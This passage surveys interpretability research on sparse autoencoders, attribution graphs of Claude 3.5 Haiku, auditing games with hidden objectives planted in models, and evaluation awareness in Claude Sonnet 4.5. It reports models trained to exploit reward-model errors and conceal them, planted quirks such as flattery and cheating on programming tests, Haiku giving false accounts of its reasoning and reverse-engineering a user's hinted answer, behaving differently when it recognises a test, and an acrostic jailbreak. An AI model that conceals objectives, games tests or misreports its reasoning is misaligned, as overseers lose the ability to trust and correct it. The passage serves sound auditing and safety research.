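All of these tests began with a concept the researchers had already named, which Peng and colleagues argue is why SAEs did worse. In detection and steering, the concept is an input, as when someone asks whether a text mentions dogs or tells the model to be less flattering. In other tasks the concept is the output, as when someone asks what makes people click on a headline. A linear probe cannot answer that question by itself, because it has to be trained on a concept someone has already chosen. An SAE supplies a long list of candidate concepts, and researchers can pick out the ones that predict clicks.

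In one example, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selected features that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. These descriptions served as hypotheses, for example that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. More of these hypotheses held up statistically than those from other methods, including asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. The same approach, applied to data on which chatbot answers people prefer, showed that people often chose toxic ones. This has some bearing on safety because developers use such data to train models.

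An unreliable feature also does less harm when a researcher uses it only to form a hypothesis. If the feature misses half of the headlines on its subject, a detector built on it fails, but the researcher can still label the headlines for that subject by other means and test the hypothesis.

The probing studies also contain examples of discovery, which allow a stricter test, namely whether a simpler tool would have found the same thing. Smith and colleagues noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated their harmful and harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. A probe could therefore score well without detecting harm. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison, so the SAE helped the linear probe that beat it. They doubted that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

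Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAE features to find problems in two datasets. In a dataset of text by people and by ChatGPT, a punctuation feature showed that the ChatGPT passages usually ended with a period and the human ones with a space. In a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not, a feature for bad grammar often didn't match the labels, and about a quarter of the labels were wrong according to three language models. But a linear probe turned up both problems too. For the punctuation, the team ran the probe over millions of tokens of ordinary text and looked at where it scored highest. On the mislabeled sentences, though, the single grammar feature was considerably more accurate than the probe.

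Bricken, Marcus and colleagues then used their discovery to attack their own classifiers. One feature that predicted "harmless" was active on requests for academic formatting, which happened to be common among the harmless training prompts. When they added such requests to 300 harmful prompts, both the feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier classified almost all of the prompts as harmless. Phrases they found by inspecting raw activations, mostly polite thanks, had far less effect. This is good evidence that features can expose a weakness in a classifier that doesn't use them. However, the baseline phrases again came from inspecting single entries of the activation. Running the whole probe over ordinary text is more effective and might have found the same weakness.

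Features are therefore useful for suggesting explanations, though simpler tools can sometimes suggest them too. A probe gives only one direction, which may mix several causes that a dictionary can show separately. Peng and colleagues' argument covers some safety needs better than others. A company that wants to block requests about biological weapons knows what it is looking for, so it has good reason to use a probe. An auditor who wants to find out what is wrong with a new model doesn't know what to look for, and Anthropic has tried SAEs in such audits. But the auditor may have no measured outcome, like the click counts, to show which of millions of features deserve attention.

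### Google DeepMind changes course

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They did not consider their own result decisive, but they worried that SAEs had also disappointed in other teams' work on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, while the few clear successes came from narrow or contrived settings. They reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods should be easier to find. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behavior.

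In December 2025, the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering a model and was instead working on problems that seemed directly relevant to making advanced AI safe. The post recommends that researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable problem on which success would be evidence of progress toward their larger goal. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something new only when those fail.

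Experience with SAEs was one of the main reasons Nanda's team changed direction, as he explains in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). The team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, without knowing how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. He says he learned little from the first half of that year and more from testing SAEs on practical tasks. SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but did worse than probes and simple steering directions when he already knew which concept he wanted to detect or steer. He also argues that recent models show worrying behavior that researchers can study directly, so they no longer have to guess which methods will matter later. His leading example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where subtracting a simple difference between activations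 helped evaluators when the model had recognized that it was being tested.

The change drew criticism. One commenter on the post argued that the most important scientific discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability methods carry extra burdens and must compete with methods that don't, so work survives by competing well, whether or not it explains anything. DeepMind's post allows for curiosity-driven work if researchers set a time limit and then validate what they find on a proxy task, and it does not call for ambitious work to stop. The probing studies also suggest that practical tests and understanding can go together. One practical test revealed a "living room" feature that does not activate on French text, and another showed how much information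 about harmful intent an SAE's reconstruction leaves out.

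## Tracing Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasoning with attribution graphs

A list of active features does not show how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. Templeton and colleagues found that features for California and for capitals helped produce the answer "Sacramento". But because their dictionary covered only one layer, they could not see what had activated the California feature or which later steps it affected. An SAE describes the residual stream at one point and does not make it easier to interpret the MLPs that turn early features into later ones.

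In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on tracing these steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explained the method and tested much of it on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output.

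### Replacing the MLPs

A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input through a few active features, so it can take the MLP's place. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For layer k, the feature strengths and the predicted MLP output are

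fₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xₖ)

ŷₖ = D₁ₖ f₁ + D₂ₖ f₂ + … + Dₖₖ fₖ

Here xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, Eₖ is the encoder for that layer, and Dⱼₖ holds the directions that features in layer j write to layer k. Training minimizes the squared error summed over all layers, plus a tanh sparsity penalty.

The cross-layer transcoder's features write to many layers, which makes the graphs shorter because models often strengthen the same information in one layer after another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed these into features in the first layer. But the longer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and if this also happens in the real model, the shorter graph does not show it.

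Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the largest version had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test passages. To exclude easy cases, the test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This match rate may not hold for Haiku. Its transcoder had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, but its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model's.

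### From replacement model to graph

Errors in one layer distort the input to the next, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version of the replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which are the weights that determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones. They hold these patterns fixed, along with the factors in the rescaling step, and add an error term at every layer and token equal to whatever the transcoder missed. This guarantees that the corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

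With attention and rescaling fixed, only multiplication by fixed weights and addition lie between one feature and the next. The influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is

influence = fₛ × wₛₜ

where fₛ is the source's strength and wₛₜ adds up every route between the two, through the residual stream and through attention. A feature's score is the sum of the influences it receives, and the feature is active if this exceeds its threshold. The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. Arrows lead out of error terms but not into them, because the method cannot explain what produced them.

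The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, and finding the important ones requires counting indirect influence. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 3 from a Texas feature, 2 from a feature for naming capitals and −1 from an error term. Its score is 4. To rank the sources, the method ignores the signs and divides by the total of 6, so the Texas feature supplies half of the input. If a Dallas feature supplies 60% of the Texas feature's input, the path from Dallas through Texas counts for 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. With M as the matrix of all these shares, the total influence along paths of every length is

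M + M² + M³ + …

Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 arrows, though there may still be hundreds of nodes. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand, so the simple diagrams in the papers depend partly on human judgment.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it only suggests how the original model works. To test it, researchers change the features' contributions in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. If the graph shows feature A activating B, and B activating C, then suppressing A weakens B almost automatically, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights as the graph. Evidence for the graph therefore has to come from the effects on C and the output.

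Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. Predictions were much worse over longer distances. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the original shifted in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they diverged more with each further layer.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

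Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorized this answer or worked it out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues computed, Dallas features activate Texas features. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

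Lindsey and colleagues grouped and labeled the features before running any interventions. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave completions that were not capitals.

They then identified a set of California features by computing a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the suppression experiments, because damaging a model can easily make it give a wrong answer but is unlikely to make it name the capital of the state they had swapped in.

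In the intervention experiments, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their original strength to change the model's output. A feature's strength is never negative in normal operation. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism, so an intervention has to overcompensate for the missing part. The researchers also typically tried each intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. The experiments therefore support a graph's broad outline better than its details.

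Other researchers have found very similar steps in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, according to *ADAG* (2026), so the two-step route is not unique to Claude.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The team hadn't expected this. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says they had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, and thought it would write word by word and pick a rhyme at the end.

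These features also influenced the words in between. The rabbit features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same intervention had no effect at any other token.

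In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made Haiku end the line with that word 70% of the time. One of the published examples for the rabbit feature ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word. The 70% figure measures how well Haiku can write toward a word that someone else has chosen, not how often it plans by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether Haiku hadn't planned in the others or the transcoder had missed the plan. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which re-examines the result on open models, notes that the original study does not report a numerical steering strength, which makes the experiment harder to repeat exactly.

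### False accounts of arithmetic

To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works out the last digit using a "lookup table" feature, which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, Haiku answered 98. The answer stayed about the right size but its last digit changed, as expected if the two paths are separate. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, but suppressing the features for 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits.

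When asked how it got 95, Haiku wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same two paths as before, with no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations written by people, but learned to add through a separate process that gave it no insight into how it adds.

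The lookup table feature was also active in text that doesn't appear to involve addition. In one citation of the journal *Polymer*, it helped Haiku predict the year 1995 by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

A wrong description of how one adds is harmless, but Haiku's reasoning was more worrying on a problem that required the cosine of 23423, which it cannot calculate directly. The user claimed to have solved the problem by hand and gotten 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and then multiplied it by 5. According to the graph, Haiku had worked backward, dividing the user's answer by 5 to find a cosine that would lead to it. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved Haiku away from 0.8.

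The researchers also changed the user's suggested answer, and Haiku's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, it kept the correct answer whatever the user suggested. Changing the hint requires no access to the model's activations, so a behavioral test could also have revealed that Haiku was following it. The graph additionally shows how the hint produced the false step. However, Lindsey and colleagues already had a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem would lack.

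### Known and unknown names

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies that it has no record of him. In the attribution graph, this reply comes from a group of "can't answer" features, which receive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. Declining to answer therefore seems to be the default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

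Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Haiku invent a sport, such as chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes made it reply with words that suggested uncertainty. But activating the features for unknown names did not make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan, contrary to what the researchers expected. The interventions that worked also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, so the circuit the researchers traced is probably incomplete.

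Lindsey and colleagues used the circuit to explain a mistake that Haiku made without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because Karpathy's name was familiar to the model. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. This suggests that some hallucinations occur because a familiar name activates these features even when the model does not have the answer.

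An ordinary attribution graph would not have revealed this circuit, because such graphs include only active features, and the response to the Jordan question depends on the inactivity of features that would otherwise be active. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, which required them to suspect what the difference might be.

### Where the graphs fail

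Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from these successes. They say that even in these cases, the findings capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The method's largest known limitation is that it doesn't explain attention. It copies attention patterns from the original model, so a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. In one example, a user asks when World War II ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku answers B, and the graph traces this to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as the right answer, because that part of the computation works by directing attention to the correct option.

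Most of the interventions also hold attention fixed, which can reverse a result. In one jailbreak, a user hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four words. Haiku started to give instructions, then began the next sentence with "However" and refused to continue. Features for the start of a new sentence seemed to help trigger the refusal. When the researchers set these features to zero with attention fixed, Haiku mostly refused without saying "However". When they let attention respond to the change, Haiku kept complying.

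Error terms can also hide important steps. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

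Feature splitting makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism found on one prompt applies to others. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that promotes this word on all of them, but each feature was active on only some of the prompts. Two graphs may therefore show the same mechanism without sharing any features.

For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues warn against overstating how ready the method is for safety audits, although Anthropic has since used features in its release assessments. They write that finding no problem in a model's graphs would be only weak evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed one.

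### Extensions and doubts

Attention between two tokens is hard to trace because it depends on pairs of features, one at each token, so the number of possible causes grows with the square of the number of features. In July 2025, Anthropic published *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which explains attention patterns through these pairs and adds the results to attribution graphs.

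The other main doubt is whether a transcoder computes its output the same way as the MLP it replaces. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder with no error on its training data might still have learned a different function that gives different results on unfamiliar inputs. Anthropic has since studied a toy model in which transcoders go wrong in this way.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that image models performed close to the original when transcoders replaced only late layers, but worse when they replaced every layer for all parts of the image. Cross-layer and ordinary transcoders did about equally well, so the cross-layer design may matter more for making graphs readable than for making the replacement accurate.

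Reading the graphs also takes a lot of work. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits on a prompt of only tens of words. A model's written reasoning can run to thousands. *ADAG* automates the grouping and labeling that researchers had done by hand, and tests the results on questions about state capitals. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to judge which graphs contain something interesting, such as a hidden intermediate step. Automatic labels may be wrong, though. Even Anthropic's researchers mislabeled several addition features when they relied on text examples alone, and they noticed only because they could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

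Researchers outside Anthropic can make graphs for open models with the software library *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, but they first need a trained transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 5 million features for Google's Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. They suggested options that need less compute, such as separate transcoders for each layer or the model's own neurons. Other researchers have since traced circuits through neurons. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses separate transcoders to extend the method to models that process both images and text.

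*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds an attribution graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and looks for structural patterns that might indicate whether the step is correct. Nobody has to read the graphs, so the check could work even if nobody understood the circuit behind a step, though it would then reveal little about what had gone wrong.

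## Finding a hidden objective planted in a Claude model

An attribution graph explains a model's response to one prompt, so an auditor who has no idea what might be wrong with the model doesn't know which prompt to pick. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested what auditors can do in that position. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue an objective and keep it secret, then asked four teams of researchers to find out what it was. Some of the teams used SAEs.

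Anthropic's summary of the paper, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), calls the exercise an auditing game. The researchers had planted the objective, so they could tell whether an auditor's answer was right, which is rarely possible in a real audit. Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model they have deliberately given a known problem.

### Planting the objective

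Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second network that learns to imitate human judgments of answers. Training pushes the chatbot toward answers that the reward model scores highly, so the chatbot can learn to exploit systematic errors in the scores. Marks and colleagues made up 52 such errors. In one, reward models give high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette. In another, they give low scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor.

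*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team first trained Haiku on synthetic documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper that presented the 52 errors as facts about all reward models. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and held back the other five as a test. The 52 behaviors share only one feature, which is that reward models supposedly score them highly. The model also exploited errors outside the 47, which it would have had no reason to do if it had only learned 47 separate habits. Anthropic therefore describes it as having one general objective, which is to do whatever it believes reward models score highly.

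At first the model readily admitted to this objective when asked. The team trained it to stop, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such admissions, which made hiding the objective another way to pursue it.

### Four teams, three correct answers

The auditing teams knew nothing about how the model had been trained. Three of them could study its weights and a representative sample of its training data, while the fourth could only query the model. After the teams had spent some time on open-ended investigation, the organizers told every team about one of the 52 behaviors and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To answer correctly, a team had to say that the model exploited systematic errors in reward models and list the errors.

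Auditors found many oddities by talking to the model. For example, it put chocolate in a sushi recipe and explained that this added depth of flavor. When asked to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. The auditors also wrote the start of its answer as private notes about what it should not mention, and the model sometimes continued these notes with a reminder to avoid the subject of reward models.

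The three teams with training data all gave the correct answer. The key step was finding the very small part of the data that described the errors. They could then read the list in those documents or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject. The best team used an SAE to find the documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The fourth team, which had neither the weights nor the data, failed. That result alone can't show which mattered more, but Anthropic considers the data crucial. It also advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that a real problem may not have a small set of documents that fully explains it.

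### From a prompt to the training documents

The best team began with a general description of the situation: "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors". They ran the model on prompts like this and used the SAE to list the active features. For each feature that looked interesting, they read the training passages that activated it most. One feature was most active on passages about errors in reward models. These passages came from the synthetic documents, so reading them gave the team the explanation directly.

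Anthropic's researchers were astonished, because this looked like a way to extract knowledge that the model had but would not reveal. Then they thought of a simpler explanation. The team's prompt and the synthetic documents are both about AI systems that behave in unintended ways, so a feature for that subject would be active on both, whether or not the model connected the documents with its own behavior.

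To test this, they ran the same sentence through semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. It found the documents about reward models just as well, without using the audited model. The winning team could therefore have reached the answer without an SAE.

A second comparison favored the SAE. Suppose an auditor notices chocolate in an omelette recipe and wants to know why. Using semantic search to find similar text in the training data only turns up more recipes. But the SAE features active while the model writes the recipe include some for errors in reward models as well as some for cooking. Switching the reward model features on and off showed that they were responsible for the chocolate. Semantic search can't provide this kind of evidence because it compares texts and doesn't show how the model processes them.

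The omelette experiment is the best evidence from the game that SAEs contribute something other methods don't, but the researchers already knew the hidden objective when they ran it. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice the reward model features among the cooking features and see why they mattered. Anthropic concluded that its work did not yet show whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

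### Automated auditors, and what the SAE had been trained on

A team of people can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the hidden objective. In July 2025, Anthropic introduced an agent built on a language model that could play it many times from the same starting point. Researchers could then compare how often the agent won with and without a given tool.

The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and look at SAE features. It solved the game in 13% of runs, often failing because it became fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Some increase is to be expected from the extra attempts alone. If each run has a 13% chance of success, four independent runs have a chance of

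1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43

of including at least one success, though something still has to recognize which run is right.

Anthropic reported that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning the game. It had also used the game while developing the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on other models.

The SAE's usefulness depended on its training data. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents in this study could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the audited model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the synthetic documents. This result fits the finding from Claude 3 Sonnet that a concept needs to appear often enough in the data to get its own feature, and supports the suspicion that the SAE had mostly served as an elaborate way to search the documents. A developer can train an SAE on a model's own training data, but this may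 not help if the problem comes from a few rare passages, or from a conclusion the model drew by combining many passages.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again with a new agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and an SAE trained only on generic text. The SAE did not reliably raise the success rate, whichever other tools the agent had. It had features for single quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but the agents' reports did not cite any feature for reward model errors in general. In the same study, a newer method that describes activations in words did help.

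Searching the training data was again effective when agents searched the right part of it. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the synthetic documents, often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. Agents with all of the training data did worse. They seemed to assume that bad behavior comes from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched there.

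An SAE did somewhat better in a replication on a different model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and used a public SAE that had never been trained on the synthetic documents. They added up each feature's strength over many prompts at the token that marks the assistant's turn, then examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One was active when the model recommended movies, encouraged users to vote or wrote numbers with needless decimal places, all of which exploit supposed errors. It was also active on mentions of the Oxford study.

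This feature seems to connect separate quirks to their common cause, which is what an auditor needs. But in the original Llama model, it responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry and machine learning terms. An auditor who relied on a label based on ordinary text might have ignored it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a blind audit of the model, and they were unsure whether the feature would have helped in one.

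The replication also shows why auditors might want such a tool. Having the original Haiku model write the user's side of a conversation revealed something about reward model errors in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a third-person text about the assistant did so in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on the Llama model after it was trained in concealment.

### A benchmark with 56 models

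Success at finding an objective planted in one model might depend on details of that model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares auditing tools on 56 models given hidden behaviors. The 14 behaviors include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. All the models in the main comparison are versions of Llama 3.3 70B.

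For each behavior, the team trained two models on example conversations and two on synthetic documents describing it. The team then trained all four not to confess, using a weaker method for one model in each pair and a stronger method for the other. The stronger method also showed the model its earlier confessions as examples of what to avoid.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behavior. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. With the best tool, which didn't use activations, it succeeded 58.0% of the time. In that tool, a second language model wrote many different plain-text openings, and the audited model continued them. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

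The SAE tool ran the audited model on 50 generic prompts, used a language model to filter out tokens whose features had no common theme, and gave the agent labels for the strongest features at each remaining token. The tool provided little benefit on any of the four types of model.

The agent used SAE features successfully in one of the cases that Sheshadri and colleagues describe in detail. The model in this case had learned from synthetic documents to criticize proposals to regulate AI. Through conversation alone, the agent found this behavior in only 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE tool, it found the behavior in 8 runs, after seeing features for AI governance and criticism of government and asking the model about AI policy. But the best tool and another that writes openings for the model's answers each succeeded in 15 runs. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions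 about activations, succeeded in 14.

In another case, the agent did not follow up on a good clue from the SAE. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the right answers only for the test cases. The SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for cheating.

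*AuditBench* calls this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce relevant evidence without making the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues note in a post about the benchmark that lists of SAE features are long, and the agent has to decide which features matter without knowing what it is looking for. A more capable agent might make better use of the lists. The weak results therefore partly reflect the agent's limits, although it did much better with other tools.

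Results also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Among models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Among models with the stronger training, these tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. The tools would have looked much more useful if the benchmark had included only the easier models.

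### Planted objectives and natural ones

The objective in the auditing game resembles a real danger in some respects. Chatbots learn to exploit flaws in reward models, which contributes to their flattery of users. The planted objective also carried over to situations outside the model's training. But developers do not normally train a model on documents that describe its own future misbehavior. As *AuditBench* acknowledges, such narrow training changes a small and readable part of what a model represents, which may make planted behaviors easier to find than behaviors that emerge more gradually.

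Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting matters. They gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The four interpretability tools in their main comparison still revealed the quirk much more clearly in some models than in others. The quirk was often harder to detect with the most realistic method, which worked it into the model's original training data instead of adding a separate training stage at the end. The researchers also tried SAEs, but left them out of the main comparison because they found little valid signal.

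Crude training does not always make an auditor's work easier, because it can also damage a model's general abilities. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examines this problem. It looked for traces of the quirk in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* with the logit lens, which converts an activation directly into words. The lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation of 0.76). A planted quirk can therefore make a tool look better or worse than it would on an ordinary model.

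A more direct approach is to test the tools on behavior that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd responses from ordinary models, then edited the prompts to find what had caused them. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names had caused the mistake.

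The researchers then gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior. Some agents could also look up the 15 strongest SAE features and their labels at up to 32 tokens at a time. These agents did no better than agents that only read the conversation. Two other tools that read activations didn't help either, and the result held for two audited models and for agents from three companies.

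Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviors are easier to investigate than natural ones because they introduce an out-of-place concept. For example, a feature for reward models stands out when the model is writing an omelette recipe. The cause of a natural behavior is more often something in the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min". Features for those names will be active simply because the model has read them, so their activity does not show that they caused the behavior.

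This test still differs from a search for a hidden objective. Most of the behaviors were simple, and a more sophisticated aim might be easier to recognize in the activations. The agents also could not switch features on or off, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. In the omelette case, researchers used that step to tie the reward model features to the chocolate. In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on reading activations as only suggestive, and ideally checking them by changing the prompt or the activations.

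## Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In September 2025, Anthropic used SAEs to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. Nobody had planted a problem in this model, so the researchers had no known answer to check their findings against. The Sonnet 4.5 *System Card* (2025) was Anthropic's first to include mechanistic interpretability among its evaluations. Most of that work dealt with whether Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognized them as tests.

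### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which would make its good behavior weak evidence of how it will behave for users. Anthropic points out that car crash tests do not have this problem, because a car cannot recognize a test.

Sonnet 4.5 often said it was being tested. In one test, a simulated user kept stating a strong political opinion and then reversing it, and Sonnet 4.5 replied, "I think you're testing me". Remarks or refusals of this kind appeared in about 13% of its conversations with Anthropic's automated auditor. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit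 that tests models for deception, saw no strategic deception but could not rule out that evaluation awareness was part of the reason.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates unprompted awareness, where a model brings up the possibility of a test without being asked, from prompted awareness, its ability to tell tests from real use when asked. Sonnet 4.5 stood out only in unprompted awareness. When AISI asked it to classify situations, it did about as well as earlier models. Anthropic concluded that the ability had probably been there since early in training, and that the model had since come to give it more weight.

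Discarding the tests in which a model mentions being tested works only if the model mentions it every time it notices. Anthropic did not rely on this assumption for its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5. According to a passage of the system card that Willison quotes, Anthropic left out the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because Haiku 4.5 had said it recognized so many of them as tests that it probably recognized the others without saying so.

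Results from two later models show that how often a model mentions being tested can be a misleading measure of its evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites AISI's finding that, when asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two models.

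### Comparing two versions of a model

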